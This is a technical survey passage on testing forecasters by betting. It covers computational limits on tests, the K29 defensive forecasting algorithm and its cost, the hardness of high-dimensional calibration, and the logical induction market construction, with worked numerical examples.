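A strategy for Skeptic that matches the factoring test is easy to describe. Skeptic waits for m, then bets all its capital on each correct digit of m's factors in turn. If the factors appear, the capital ends at 1 divided by the probability that Forecaster gave them, so it exceeds 1/ε exactly when Forecaster fails the test. In the example with m = 15 and constant forecasts of 0.5, Skeptic doubles its capital six times and finishes with 64.

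A quick test need not give a quick betting strategy. The record test only has to multiply the factors in the record, but Skeptic has to know them before Reality reveals them.

Suppose Reality secretly chooses two large primes p and q at random, announces their product, and then reveals p followed by q. Once p is known, a division gives q. A quick Skeptic can bet on the digits of q, so Forecaster has to predict them. For p, a quick Skeptic is no better off than a quick Forecaster. If factoring such products is hard, Forecaster can fail the test on p without giving any quick bettor a reliable way to profit. (A strategy with one particular p written into its program could win once. A long program of this kind would have a tiny weight in a mixture of strategies, and it would be useless against the next product.)

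The gap between checking and betting arises because the answer has many digits. With a single binary outcome y, Skeptic can run the check on both possible outcomes before betting. Write A(1) and A(0) for the two results, each 1 or 0. If Skeptic stakes s = A(1) − A(0) at forecast p, the gain is

s(y − p) = A(y) − [pA(1) + (1 − p)A(0)].

The bet's payoff is the actual result of the check minus its average at Forecaster's odds. Betting therefore takes only about twice as much computation as checking. But trying all the possibilities for a prime with 1,024 binary digits would mean running the check up to 2¹⁰²⁴ times.

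*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions of single binary outcomes, such as whether a patient survives for five years. A *distinguisher* is a program that tries to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. The paper shows that if distinguishers are given only a patient's data, prediction and outcome, some predictor of size at most proportional to s/ε² can fool every distinguisher of size s to within ε. For example, if half the patients are certain to survive and half certain to die, but no quick program can tell which are which, then no quick distinguisher can fault a prediction of 0.5 for everyone.

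The result changes if distinguishers can also query the predictor's forecasts for other patients. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if BPP ≠ PSPACE, there are outcomes for which no polynomial-time predictor can fool a certain set of quick distinguishers. In their construction, the outcomes encode the answers to a sequence of increasingly hard problems. A distinguisher uses the predictor's answers to one problem to check its answers to the next, which the distinguisher could not work out alone.

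They also prove a sharper bound, assuming that counting groups of k mutually linked points in a network becomes rapidly harder as k grows. The usual case for such assumptions relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long programs must take to solve certain logical puzzles. Rousseau notes that proofs refuting this hypothesis appeared in October 2026, so the sharper bound has lost much of its support.

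### Tests that can wait

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that ignorant forecasters can still pass record tests when the game has no fixed end. These tests may fail a forecaster at any time, but only on the basis of the forecasts and outcomes so far. If such a test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can, by randomizing, pass it with a probability as close to 1 − ε as desired. Shmaya extended the result to tests that give their verdict only after infinitely many rounds, provided they belong to the broad class of Borel tests.

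The forecasters in these theorems need not be computable. Assuming that all probabilities are rational, Hu and Shmaya construct a polynomial-time test that passes the truth but that no computable forecaster can ignorantly pass. The test goes through a list of all programs and, for each one, looks for a sequence of outcomes on which it does badly. Program number m receives ε/2ᵐ⁺¹ of the permitted error, so the total is at most ε.

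Some programs on the list never produce an answer, so the test works on each for a limited time and returns to it later. To stay within polynomial time, in round n it examines only about the first √n rounds and spends at most √n steps on each beginning of the record. The test therefore falls further behind as the game goes on, but it eventually fails the same forecasters as a slower version would.

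If the number of rounds is fixed, a program can still search a finite list of forecasting rules to find a forecaster that ignorantly passes. If it isn't fixed, the first forecast has to suit every possible length of the game. Hu and Shmaya prove that a forecaster can pass any computable test if it has access to a solution of the halting problem, which would reveal which programs eventually stop.

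One can also infer from their theorem that withstanding quick bettors is different from passing quick tests, even if factoring turns out to be easy. Skeptic has to place each bet before the outcome, so its computation cannot lag behind the game. A forecaster that takes slightly more than polynomial time can therefore withstand all polynomial-time strategies that are continuous and never go into debt, by running them under growing time limits. Since this forecaster is a program, Hu and Shmaya's test fails it on some sequence of outcomes, but on that sequence no strategy of weight w can multiply its money by much more than 1/w.

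### When Reality is a quick program

Fortnow and Vohra's tests expose a forecaster only if Reality produces outcomes that are hard to predict but easy to check. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) assumed that Reality is itself a polynomial-time program. They proved that if a polynomial-time test passes forecasters who know Reality's probabilities, a polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing about them can also pass it with high probability. Limiting everyone's computing power, including Reality's, therefore restores Sandroni's conclusion.

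In the example of the two secret primes, Reality can quickly pick the primes and multiply them. But someone who has read Reality's program still does not know which primes it picked, and cannot quickly compute the probability of the next digit. Quick forecasters would fail the factoring test whether or not they know the program, so failing it does not show that a forecaster is ignorant of how Reality works.

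The same difference between running a process and predicting its next step appears in *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In each round, a learner sees a new item and guesses its label, 0 or 1. A fixed rule from a class of limited complexity determines the labels. The paper describes one algorithm whose share of wrong guesses tends to zero for every source of items that runs within a given polynomial time limit, even if the items depend on one another in complicated ways. The algorithm practises on complete sequences from a universal simulator, which combines all such sources.

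A simulator that could continue the sequence seen so far would be more useful. Voitovych and colleagues show that continuing the sequence is hard if there are *one-way functions*, which are quick to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Their algorithm avoids the obstacle because it only has to learn the labelling rule, not the probabilities of the items.

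### Other ways to expose ignorance

Olszewski and Sandroni point to tests that an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate. These tests require the forecaster to present a complete theory at the start, including a forecast for every history that might occur. The inspector can then use a claim such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow. Forecasters who publish only their next forecast, as in the betting game, give the inspector no such claims to use.

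Restricting Reality can also make a test harder for uninformed forecasters to pass. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories (2013)* constructs a test for sequences whose probabilities do not depend on the order of the outcomes. The test uses only the published forecasts. An informed forecaster is likely to pass it, but an uninformed one cannot be sure of passing.

Another approach compares forecasters with one another. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts, for example on the days when one forecaster says 30% and another says 60%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability one. When such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant rival has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes. *Testing Decision Makers without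 Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly compares advisers who recommend decisions. Past records do not show what would have happened under the other advice, so the test itself influences which decisions people make.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) redefines an expert as someone who can acquire information and refine their beliefs, but who may know no more than anyone else at the start. Contracts that depend on predictions can then separate experts from non-experts.

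## What one forecast costs to compute

Tests built on factoring may take enormous computing power to pass, but tests of calibration and resolution are much easier. When each event has only two outcomes, Forecaster just has to find a zero of a function of one variable. With many outcomes, or many questions at once, finding a safe forecast can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a game. For calibration, recent algorithms avoid that search by randomizing, but their guarantees take extremely long to become useful.

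### The K29 algorithm

Vovk and colleagues turned their mixture of calibration tests into a simple algorithm called K29. In round n, it works with the function

S(p) = K(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + … + K(p, pₙ₋₁)(yₙ₋₁ − pₙ₋₁).

S is a weighted sum of the past errors yᵢ − pᵢ. The weight K(p, pᵢ) measures how similar the past forecast pᵢ is to the trial forecast p. As in the original theorem, Forecaster announces a zero of S, or the appropriate end point if S has none.

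A similarity function of this kind is a *kernel* if it equals the inner product of two possibly infinite feature lists, K(p, q) = Φ(p) · Φ(q). Vovk and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(p − q)²/(4σ²)), in their experiments. It equals 1 when the two forecasts are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ.

Bisection finds the zero:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
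2. Compute S at the midpoint.
3. If S is positive there, keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then announce the midpoint of what remains.

The end points need no separate check, because if S is positive everywhere, the intervals simply shrink towards 1.

For example, let σ = 0.1 and suppose the first three rounds went like this:

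| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

For the trial forecast 0.5, the three errors have weights of 0.78, 1 and 0.37, so

S(0.5) = 0.78 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.37 × 0.7 ≈ −0.29.

The sum is negative because the event happened less often than predicted after forecasts similar to 0.5. The next forecast should therefore be lower, and bisection continues in the lower half:

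| Trial forecast p | S(p) | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.290 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.202 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0.001 | 0.4375 to 0.5 |

The zero is at about 0.438, just above the fourth trial value. Vovk and colleagues stopped after ten halvings, which leaves an interval about 0.001 wide.

The kernel can compare the data as well as the forecasts. Suppose today's air pressure is the same as in rounds 1 and 2 but very different from round 3, so the third error gets only a tenth of its previous weight. The forecast then rises to about 0.48.

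K29 comes from the calibration accounts described earlier. Each weight Iⱼ has two accounts, which stake εIⱼ(p) and −εIⱼ(p) times their capital. Let Eⱼ be the sum of Iⱼ(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over past rounds. If ε is tiny, the two accounts hold about 1 + εEⱼ and 1 − εEⱼ, relative to their starting money. Their combined stake is therefore

εIⱼ(p)(1 + εEⱼ) − εIⱼ(p)(1 − εEⱼ) = 2ε²Iⱼ(p)Eⱼ.

The factor 2ε² doesn't affect where the zeros are. Without it, the stakes of all the accounts add up to S(p), with K(p, pᵢ) equal to the sum of Iⱼ(p)Iⱼ(pᵢ) over all j. If the weights are densely spaced bell curves, this sum is close to the Gaussian kernel. Forecaster can therefore defend against a very large number of accounts without tracking any of them. Vovk and colleagues later derived K29 more directly from a law of large numbers that Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1929, and the algorithm is named after that result.

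### Counting the operations

In round n, each trial forecast takes n − 1 kernel evaluations, one for each past round. Over T rounds, that is about T²/2 evaluations for each halving done per round. With ten halvings per round, 10,000 rounds take about 500 million evaluations, which is easy for a computer, but a million rounds take about 5 trillion. Forecaster also has to store every past forecast and outcome, and the past data too if the kernel uses them.

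The number of trial forecasts grows much more slowly. An approximate zero is enough, since Forecaster can allow Skeptic a tiny gain in each round. Perdomo and Recht count about log₂(1/ε) trials to bring S within ε of zero, though a steep S needs more. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 0.01, for example, S can become very steep after a million rounds, but 46 halvings are always enough to bring it within a millionth of zero.

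If the feature list Φ is finite, with d entries, Forecaster can update a running error sum for each feature instead of revisiting past rounds. S(p) is the inner product of Φ(xₙ, p) with these d sums. If each feature is quick to compute, a trial takes about d operations, however long the game has lasted. With 100 features and 46 trials, a forecast takes about 4,600 multiplications, while the kernel version would need 46 million kernel evaluations after a million rounds.

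Some feature lists make even bisection unnecessary. To compete with linear predictors, Perdomo and Recht use a list consisting of the number 1, the forecast p and the data x. S is then linear in p, so a single division gives its zero.

The kernel version is useful when the feature list is very long or infinite. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 numbers and Forecaster wants a feature for every product of two of them. The kernel (1 + x · x′)² includes all these products and takes about 1,000 multiplications to evaluate, whereas the explicit list has 501,501 entries. The kernel version therefore takes less computation for about the first 500 rounds, and the explicit list takes less after that. If the list is infinite, only the kernel version is possible.

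### The price of a sharper test

K29 protects against every test in its kernel's class at once. The class contains the functions h that are weighted sums of the kernel's features, h(x, p) = v · Φ(x, p). The *norm* of h, written ‖h‖, is the length of the shortest list of weights v that produces h. If no feature list Φ(x, p) is longer than M, then after T rounds

|Σ h(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)| ≤ ‖h‖ · M · √T,

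whatever Reality does.

The error vector, the sum of Φ(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ) over all rounds, has length at most M√T by the earlier bookkeeping argument. The left side of the bound is the inner product of v with this vector, so it is at most the product of their lengths.

The bound grows like √T, so the average error shrinks like 1/√T, and four times as many rounds halve it. The norm determines how many rounds a particular test requires. Perdomo and Recht illustrate this with a kernel that Vovk introduced for calibration,

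K(p, q) = ½ min(p, q)² + ½ min(1 − p, 1 − q)² + 5/6,

for which M² = 4/3. The squared norm of a function is the square of its average over the interval from 0 to 1, plus the average of its squared slope. A function with values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 has a norm of at most √2.

A test of calibration near a forecast α can use a bump function that equals 1 at α and falls linearly to 0 at a distance ε on either side. Its average is ε. Its slope is 1/ε or −1/ε over a total length of 2ε, so its average squared slope is 2/ε. The norm is therefore √(ε² + 2/ε), which is about 4.5 for ε = 0.1 and 14.1 for ε = 0.01.

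A narrower bump also covers fewer forecasts. If the forecasts are spread evenly, the weights of a bump add up to about εT, and the bound on the average error near α is about 1.63/(ε^1.5 √T). By this bound, Forecaster needs about 1.1 million rounds to guarantee an average error of at most 0.05 with ε = 0.1, and about 1.1 billion with ε = 0.01.

These numbers are pessimistic. The exact bound replaces M√T with the square root of the sum of (yₜ − pₜ)²K over all rounds, where K is evaluated on each round paired with itself. This bound is smaller when the forecasts are close to the outcomes.

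Testing resolution takes more rounds, because the bump must then be narrow in the data as well as in the forecast. Vovk and colleagues multiply the bump for the forecast by another bump for each number in the data, with the kernel ½ exp(−|x − x′|) for each, and this multiplies the norms too. If the data are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, each additional number multiplies the rounds needed by about 1,000 when ε = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore useful for broad patterns in the data, or for a few well-chosen features, but not for narrow regions of high-dimensional data.

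### More than two outcomes

For three or more outcomes, the forecast f is a list of probabilities and S(f) is a list of stakes. Vovk and colleagues proved that K29's guarantee still holds, with an additional constant that depends on the set of outcomes. The √T rate is the same for any number of outcomes, provided Forecaster can find a forecast that satisfies

S(f) · (y − f) ≤ 0 for every possible outcome y.

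Perdomo and Recht note that this condition is a *variational inequality*, a type of problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1960s. Equivalently, f is a fixed point of the map from the earlier existence proof. That map moves a forecast in the direction of Skeptic's stakes and then back to the nearest permitted forecast.

With two outcomes, the sign of S at the midpoint shows which half of the interval must contain a safe forecast, so bisection can find one. This no longer works with three outcomes, because S(f) is then a vector at a point in the triangle of forecasts, and the safe forecast need not lie in the direction the vector points.

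Trying every forecast on a grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows. In steps of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 92,378 for ten, and about 43 trillion for a hundred. The number also grows quickly when a forecast covers many yes-or-no questions. For example, there are 11ᵈ ways to forecast the chance of rain in each of d cities.

The search for a forecast is easy if Skeptic's stakes don't depend on it. Forecaster then gives probability 1 to the outcome on which Skeptic's ticket pays the most. But tests with such stakes can't detect poor calibration. Vovk and colleagues mentioned standard methods for finding zeros, such as Newton–Raphson, but wanted a method guaranteed to finish within a set time. Logical induction, which sets prices for many sentences at once, faces the same kind of search and is very slow.

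### Why deterministic calibration is hard

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, gave evidence that no fast method exists in general. Weak calibration, like smooth calibration, uses gradual weights instead of sharp bins. It divides the space of forecasts into small cells of diameter less than ε and splits each forecast's error among the corners of its cell, giving nearer corners more. The weak calibration error is the sum of the lengths of the accumulated errors at all corners, divided by T.

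The hardness result depends on *PPAD*, the class of problems that a program can reduce in polynomial time to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly random, where neither player can do better by switching. Every finite game has one, so the only difficulty is finding it. Hazan and Kakade proved that a fast enough weakly calibrated forecaster would let a randomized program solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, which they consider unlikely.

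To find an equilibrium of a game in which each player has d strategies, they make the forecaster predict the game:

1. The forecaster announces probabilities for all d² pairs of moves.
2. Each player chooses a best response to the forecast of the other's move, smoothed so that a small change in the forecast changes the response only slightly.
3. The program draws a pair of moves from these responses and reports it to the forecaster as the outcome.
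4. After many rounds, the program picks a round at random, moves its forecast to a nearby corner, and returns the players' responses to that corner.

Calibrated forecasts must on average match the responses they cause, and a forecast that does so is close to an equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, a forecast that both players will choose rock leads both to choose paper, so it can't stay calibrated. Play agrees with the forecast only when the forecast gives all three moves equal chances.

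If the assumption about PPAD is right, the theorem shows that no deterministic program running in total time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of outcomes can achieve a weak calibration error of ε^c, for any constant c > 0, at every precision ε and on every sequence of outcomes. The time limit covers all rounds together, so a program that computes each forecast quickly can still exceed it if it needs too many rounds.

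The theorem does not rule out fast algorithms for a fixed number of outcomes, such as K29 for two outcomes. It also does not rule out algorithms that are fast for a fixed accuracy ε and slow down only as ε shrinks, because the proof requires ε to be below 1/d³, where d is the number of strategies per player. For a game with ten strategies per player, which has 100 outcomes, ε must be below 0.001. The theorem also does not cover randomized forecasters, as Peng (2025) points out in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*.

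### Random forecasts from past averages

Ordinary calibration, which groups only identical forecasts, requires randomization. The classical algorithms for d outcomes choose forecasts from a grid. To bring the average error down to ε, they need a number of rounds that grows like (1/ε)ᵈ, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Peng found the first algorithm for which this number is polynomial in d at any fixed ε. It needs roughly d^(1/ε²) rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms of 1/ε in the exponent.

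The algorithm keeps about (ln d)/ε² simple forecasters and picks one at random each day, without solving any equations. Each forecaster announces the frequencies of the outcomes over a recent period, and the periods range from short stretches to the whole game. Drawing a day's forecast takes about d log(1/ε) operations.

Past frequencies can be poor forecasts. If a sunny month is followed by a rainy one, the first month's frequencies are useless for predicting the second. Peng's proof uses entropy, which measures how evenly the outcomes are spread. Each month has only one kind of weather, so its entropy is zero, but the two months together have positive entropy. More generally, when the frequencies of a long period predict its parts badly, the parts have noticeably lower entropy on average than the whole. Entropy is at most ln d and can't fall below zero, so this can't happen at many levels.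 Most of the simple forecasters therefore do well, and so does a random choice among them.

Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of rounds to d^(C/ε) for some constant C. Their algorithm achieves the same rate for d yes-or-no questions at once, for which all earlier bounds were exponential in d. It has two steps, both of which use the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, from the most recent item to the oldest, scaled to add up to 1:

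1. After each round, store the weighted average of all outcomes so far.
2. In the next round, announce one of the stored averages at random, with the same weights as probabilities.

For example, suppose the outcomes of a single yes-or-no question in the first three rounds are 1, 0 and 1. The stored averages are 1, 0.25 and about 0.78. In the fourth round, the algorithm announces 0.78 with probability 65%, 0.25 with probability 22% and 1 with probability 13%.

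Every stored average matches the outcomes before it, so its calibration error depends on how much the outcomes change after it is stored. Fishelson and Mohri prove that no other fixed weights improve their method's bound by more than a constant factor. Computing the averages directly would take about dn operations in round n, but a fast Fourier transform reduces this to about d(log T)² per round on average.

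This bound applies when the announced probabilities themselves are the forecast. If Forecaster must announce a single draw, it may rarely repeat a forecast, and a forecast of 0.5 is always off by 0.5 from a single outcome. Fishelson and Mohri solve this by keeping the probabilities fixed for a block of rounds, making a new draw each round, and storing averages only at the end of the block. The number of rounds is still d^(C/ε), with a larger C. The guarantee then holds only on average over the draws, and Reality must choose each outcome before seeing the draw.

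In the following table, n is the current round, and ε is the permitted distance of S from zero in the first two rows and the permitted average calibration error in the last two.

| Method | Tests it withstands | Work in one round | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| K29, two outcomes | All functions in the kernel's class | About n kernel evaluations for each of about log(1/ε) trials | Accumulated error at most norm × M√T |
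| d features, two outcomes | Weighted sums of the features | About d operations for each of about log(1/ε) trials | Same as K29 |
| K29, many outcomes | All functions in the kernel's class | A fixed-point search, slow in general | Accumulated error at most norm × constant × √T |
| Peng | Calibration for d outcomes | About d log(1/ε) operations | Average error ε after roughly d^(1/ε²) rounds |
| Fishelson and Mohri | Calibration for d outcomes or d yes-or-no questions | About d(log T)² operations | Average error ε after d^(C/ε) rounds |

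Each round in the last two rows takes little computation, but the bounds require far too many rounds. For 100 outcomes and ε = 0.1, Peng's formula gives more than 10^1,800 rounds. Fishelson and Mohri's bound on the average error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/ln T, so halving it requires squaring the number of rounds. When outcomes and forecasts are vectors of length at most 1, their explicit constant gives about 10^123 rounds for ε = 0.1, whatever the dimension. The algorithms may do much better on real data, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

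Better proofs can improve these numbers only so far. Peng shows that any algorithm needs at least d^(c log(1/ε)) rounds for some constant c > 0, so the number of rounds can't be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that, with enough possible outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε. Calibration is much easier with two outcomes. Fishelson and Mohri cite a 2026 algorithm whose total error grows no faster than T^0.663, while Peng cites a proof that no algorithm can guarantee less than about T^0.543. Even that lower bound is worse than the √T that K29 achieves against continuous tests.

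Both new algorithms also use only past outcomes, so they defend against bettors who look at the forecast but not against bettors who also use other data, such as a barometer reading.

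## Logical induction

A defensive forecaster learns each outcome at the end of the round. A mathematical question already has an answer, but a reasoner may take years to compute it, or never manage to. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, extended testing by betting to such questions. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices of shares in mathematical sentences, and require that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at those prices. They also constructed a program that meets this requirement by searching each day for prices at which a known trader can gain almost nothing, which is also the central step in defensive forecasting.

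### Probabilities for unproved sentences

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might assign 10% probability to the claim that it is a 7. This violates the laws of probability, which require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, every sentence implies the claim, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

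The classical Dutch book argument is just as demanding. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can pay 0.1 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker requirement that a limited reasoner could meet. The new criterion weakens the old one by requiring the bookmaker to work out the bets in polynomial time and by counting only unlimited gains against the reasoner.

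Garrabrant and colleagues want prices that give useful estimates of whether a sentence is true before a proof is found. A program could meet some of the usual demands by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards, but these probabilities are useless to anyone who needs an estimate earlier.

### The criterion

The definition has five ingredients:

- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
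- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The number Pₙ(φ), a fraction from 0 to 1, is the price on day n of a share in the sentence φ. The share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.
- A *trader* supplies a trading strategy for each day. The strategy names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each, where a negative number means selling. The formula may use all prices up to and including today's, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x). Every such formula is continuous in the prices.
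- A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a time bounded by a power of n.
- A *world* labels every sentence true or false. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

Buying s shares of φ on day i is worth s(W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)) in world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. A trader's net worth in W on day n is the total worth of its trades through that day. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worths, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*.

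For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 10. On day 9 the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 4.5. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world. The trader's net worth is 5 on day 10 and grows by 0.5 a day after that, so the trader exploits the market.

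A trader can profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. If the deductive process later yields "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

Under the definition, gains also count if they occur in only some of the plausible worlds. Suppose φ can be neither proved nor disproved, but its price tends to 0. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The shares cost less than 1 in total, but in the worlds where φ is true their value grows without limit. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence must therefore converge to a number above 0 and, by the same argument, below 1.

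### What unexploitable prices must do

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader who would exploit any market that lacked the property. For instance, every price must converge. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making at least 0.2 per cycle. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has a limiting price of 1.

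If a sequence of theorems is easy to write down, a logical inductor learns to give them high prices before they are proved, even though they may be very hard to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let the nth sentence be the claim that it does so on input n. Proving the nth sentence may require running the program for a very long time, yet its price on day n tends to 1. If that price kept falling below 1 − ε, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least ε, and start again.

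If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor's price for "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10%. More exactly, the sequence must look random under every rule for selecting digits that can use the inductor's prices.

Sentences can refer to their own prices. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. This is the same rule Dawid's Reality uses to choose outcomes. A trader who could buy below 0.5 and sell otherwise would win at any price, but trading formulas must be continuous in the prices, which rules out such a sudden switch. The price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.5, as defensive forecasts do against Dawid's Reality.

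### Building the market

The program consists of three subroutines.

On day *n*, *MarketMaker* receives the trading strategy before it sets prices. It searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the resulting trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ under every labelling of the sentences as true or false. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are exact prices at which the trade cannot gain, and continuity guarantees that some list of fractions is close enough. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

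*Budgeter* stops a trader from losing more than a budget b. It scales down the day's order if the possible loss in any plausible world exceeds the money the trader has left there. For example, if a trader with a budget of 5 has already lost 3 in some plausible world and would lose another 4 there today, Budgeter halves the order. Because the full order would have exceeded the budget, Budgeter also cancels all of this trader's later orders. If a trader never comes close to losing b, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged.

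*TradingFirm* combines all efficiently computable traders into one, listing them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. Trader k joins on day k. Because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader needs to risk, TradingFirm runs each trader with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together, these weighted traders can lose at most the sum of b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2.

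Each day, TradingFirm outputs its combined strategy, and MarketMaker sets prices in response that keep TradingFirm's total gain below 1. If some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices, its account would grow without limit, given a large enough budget. TradingFirm holds a fixed share of that account and can lose at most 2 on everything else, so its total gain would also grow without limit. This contradicts the bound of 1, so no such trader exists.

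### The same condition as in 2005

To prove that safe prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues add the number of shares the trader would buy to the price, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. For a single sentence with price p and stake S(p), they look for a solution of

p = clip(p + S(p)),

where clip replaces any number above 1 by 1 and any number below 0 by 0. There are three ways to satisfy the equation:

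- p lies strictly between 0 and 1, and S(p) = 0;
- p = 1, and S(1) is at least zero;
- p = 0, and S(0) is at most zero.

These are exactly the safe forecasts of the 2005 theorem. At a price strictly between 0 and 1, any nonzero stake would gain on one of the two outcomes. At a price of 1, selling can gain but buying cannot, and at a price of 0 the reverse holds.

With S(p) = p − 0.5, for example, the solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1, the same three safe forecasts as before.

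The correspondence extends to many sentences. Clipping each price separately gives the nearest point in the cube of all possible price lists. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues used the same kind of map in their proof for multidimensional forecasts.

### Where the two theories differ

| | Defensive forecasting | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Known at the end of each round | Known when a proof appears, if ever |
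| Objects of the forecast | Usually one new event per round | A growing list of sentences, linked by logic and priced again each day |
| Bettors | One continuous strategy or a chosen mixture | All polynomial-time traders |
| Guarantee | A bound on capital in every round | No unlimited gain |
| Coherence | Forecaster can enforce it in every round | Only in the limit |

Late outcomes can make learning extremely slow. Suppose the nth theorem in an easily written sequence is proved on day 10ⁿ. The trader in the argument above holds one share at a time and buys only the current day's theorem. It buys the first theorem on day 1, waits until day 10 for the proof, and then buys the tenth theorem, which is not proved until day 10 billion. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose such traders for ease of proof and that a cleverer one would profit faster. Still, no trader can prove a profit before the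 deductive process has caught up.

Prices become coherent late because the traders, rather than MarketMaker, link the prices of related sentences. MarketMaker protects against every labelling of the sentences, including contradictory ones, so its condition doesn't require the prices of φ and "not φ" to add up to 1. Suppose these prices are p and q, and a trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each sentence. Then p + q = 1 at any safe price list. If the sum were smaller, the trader would buy both sentences, and both prices would have to be 1, which contradicts the assumption. If it were larger, the trader would sell both, and both prices would have to be 0, which is again a contradiction. If a second trader buys 0.6 − p shares of φ and doesn't trade "not φ", the only safe prices are 0.6 for φ and 0.4 for "not φ", although neither trader alone would determine the second price.

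A forecaster in the style of Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues would instead choose prices from the convex hull of the possible outcomes, so that p + q = 1 from the start. This works for weather outcomes such as sun, rain and snow, but for arithmetic it would require knowing which combinations of sentences are consistent, which no program can determine in general.

The program satisfies a stronger guarantee than its criterion requires. The criterion only distinguishes finite from infinite gains, but the proof implies that trader k with budget b never gains more than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in any plausible world. This is because TradingFirm gains less than 1 overall, loses at most 2 on its other accounts, and holds a share of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in this trader's account. The limit has the same form as the 1/w bound for mixtures in defensive forecasting. With a budget of 1, it is 6,144 for trader 10 and about 7.6 × 10³⁰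 for trader 100.

### Credit for the idea

Neither Vovk nor Shafer appears in the related-work section or references of *Logical Induction*. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the use of bets to the Dutch book arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and the combination of many simple experts to Solomonoff. They cite Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock for the idea of treating beliefs as market prices. The market of Kelly bettors in that work also sets prices that balance supply and demand. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, also discusses related work without mentioning defensive forecasting.

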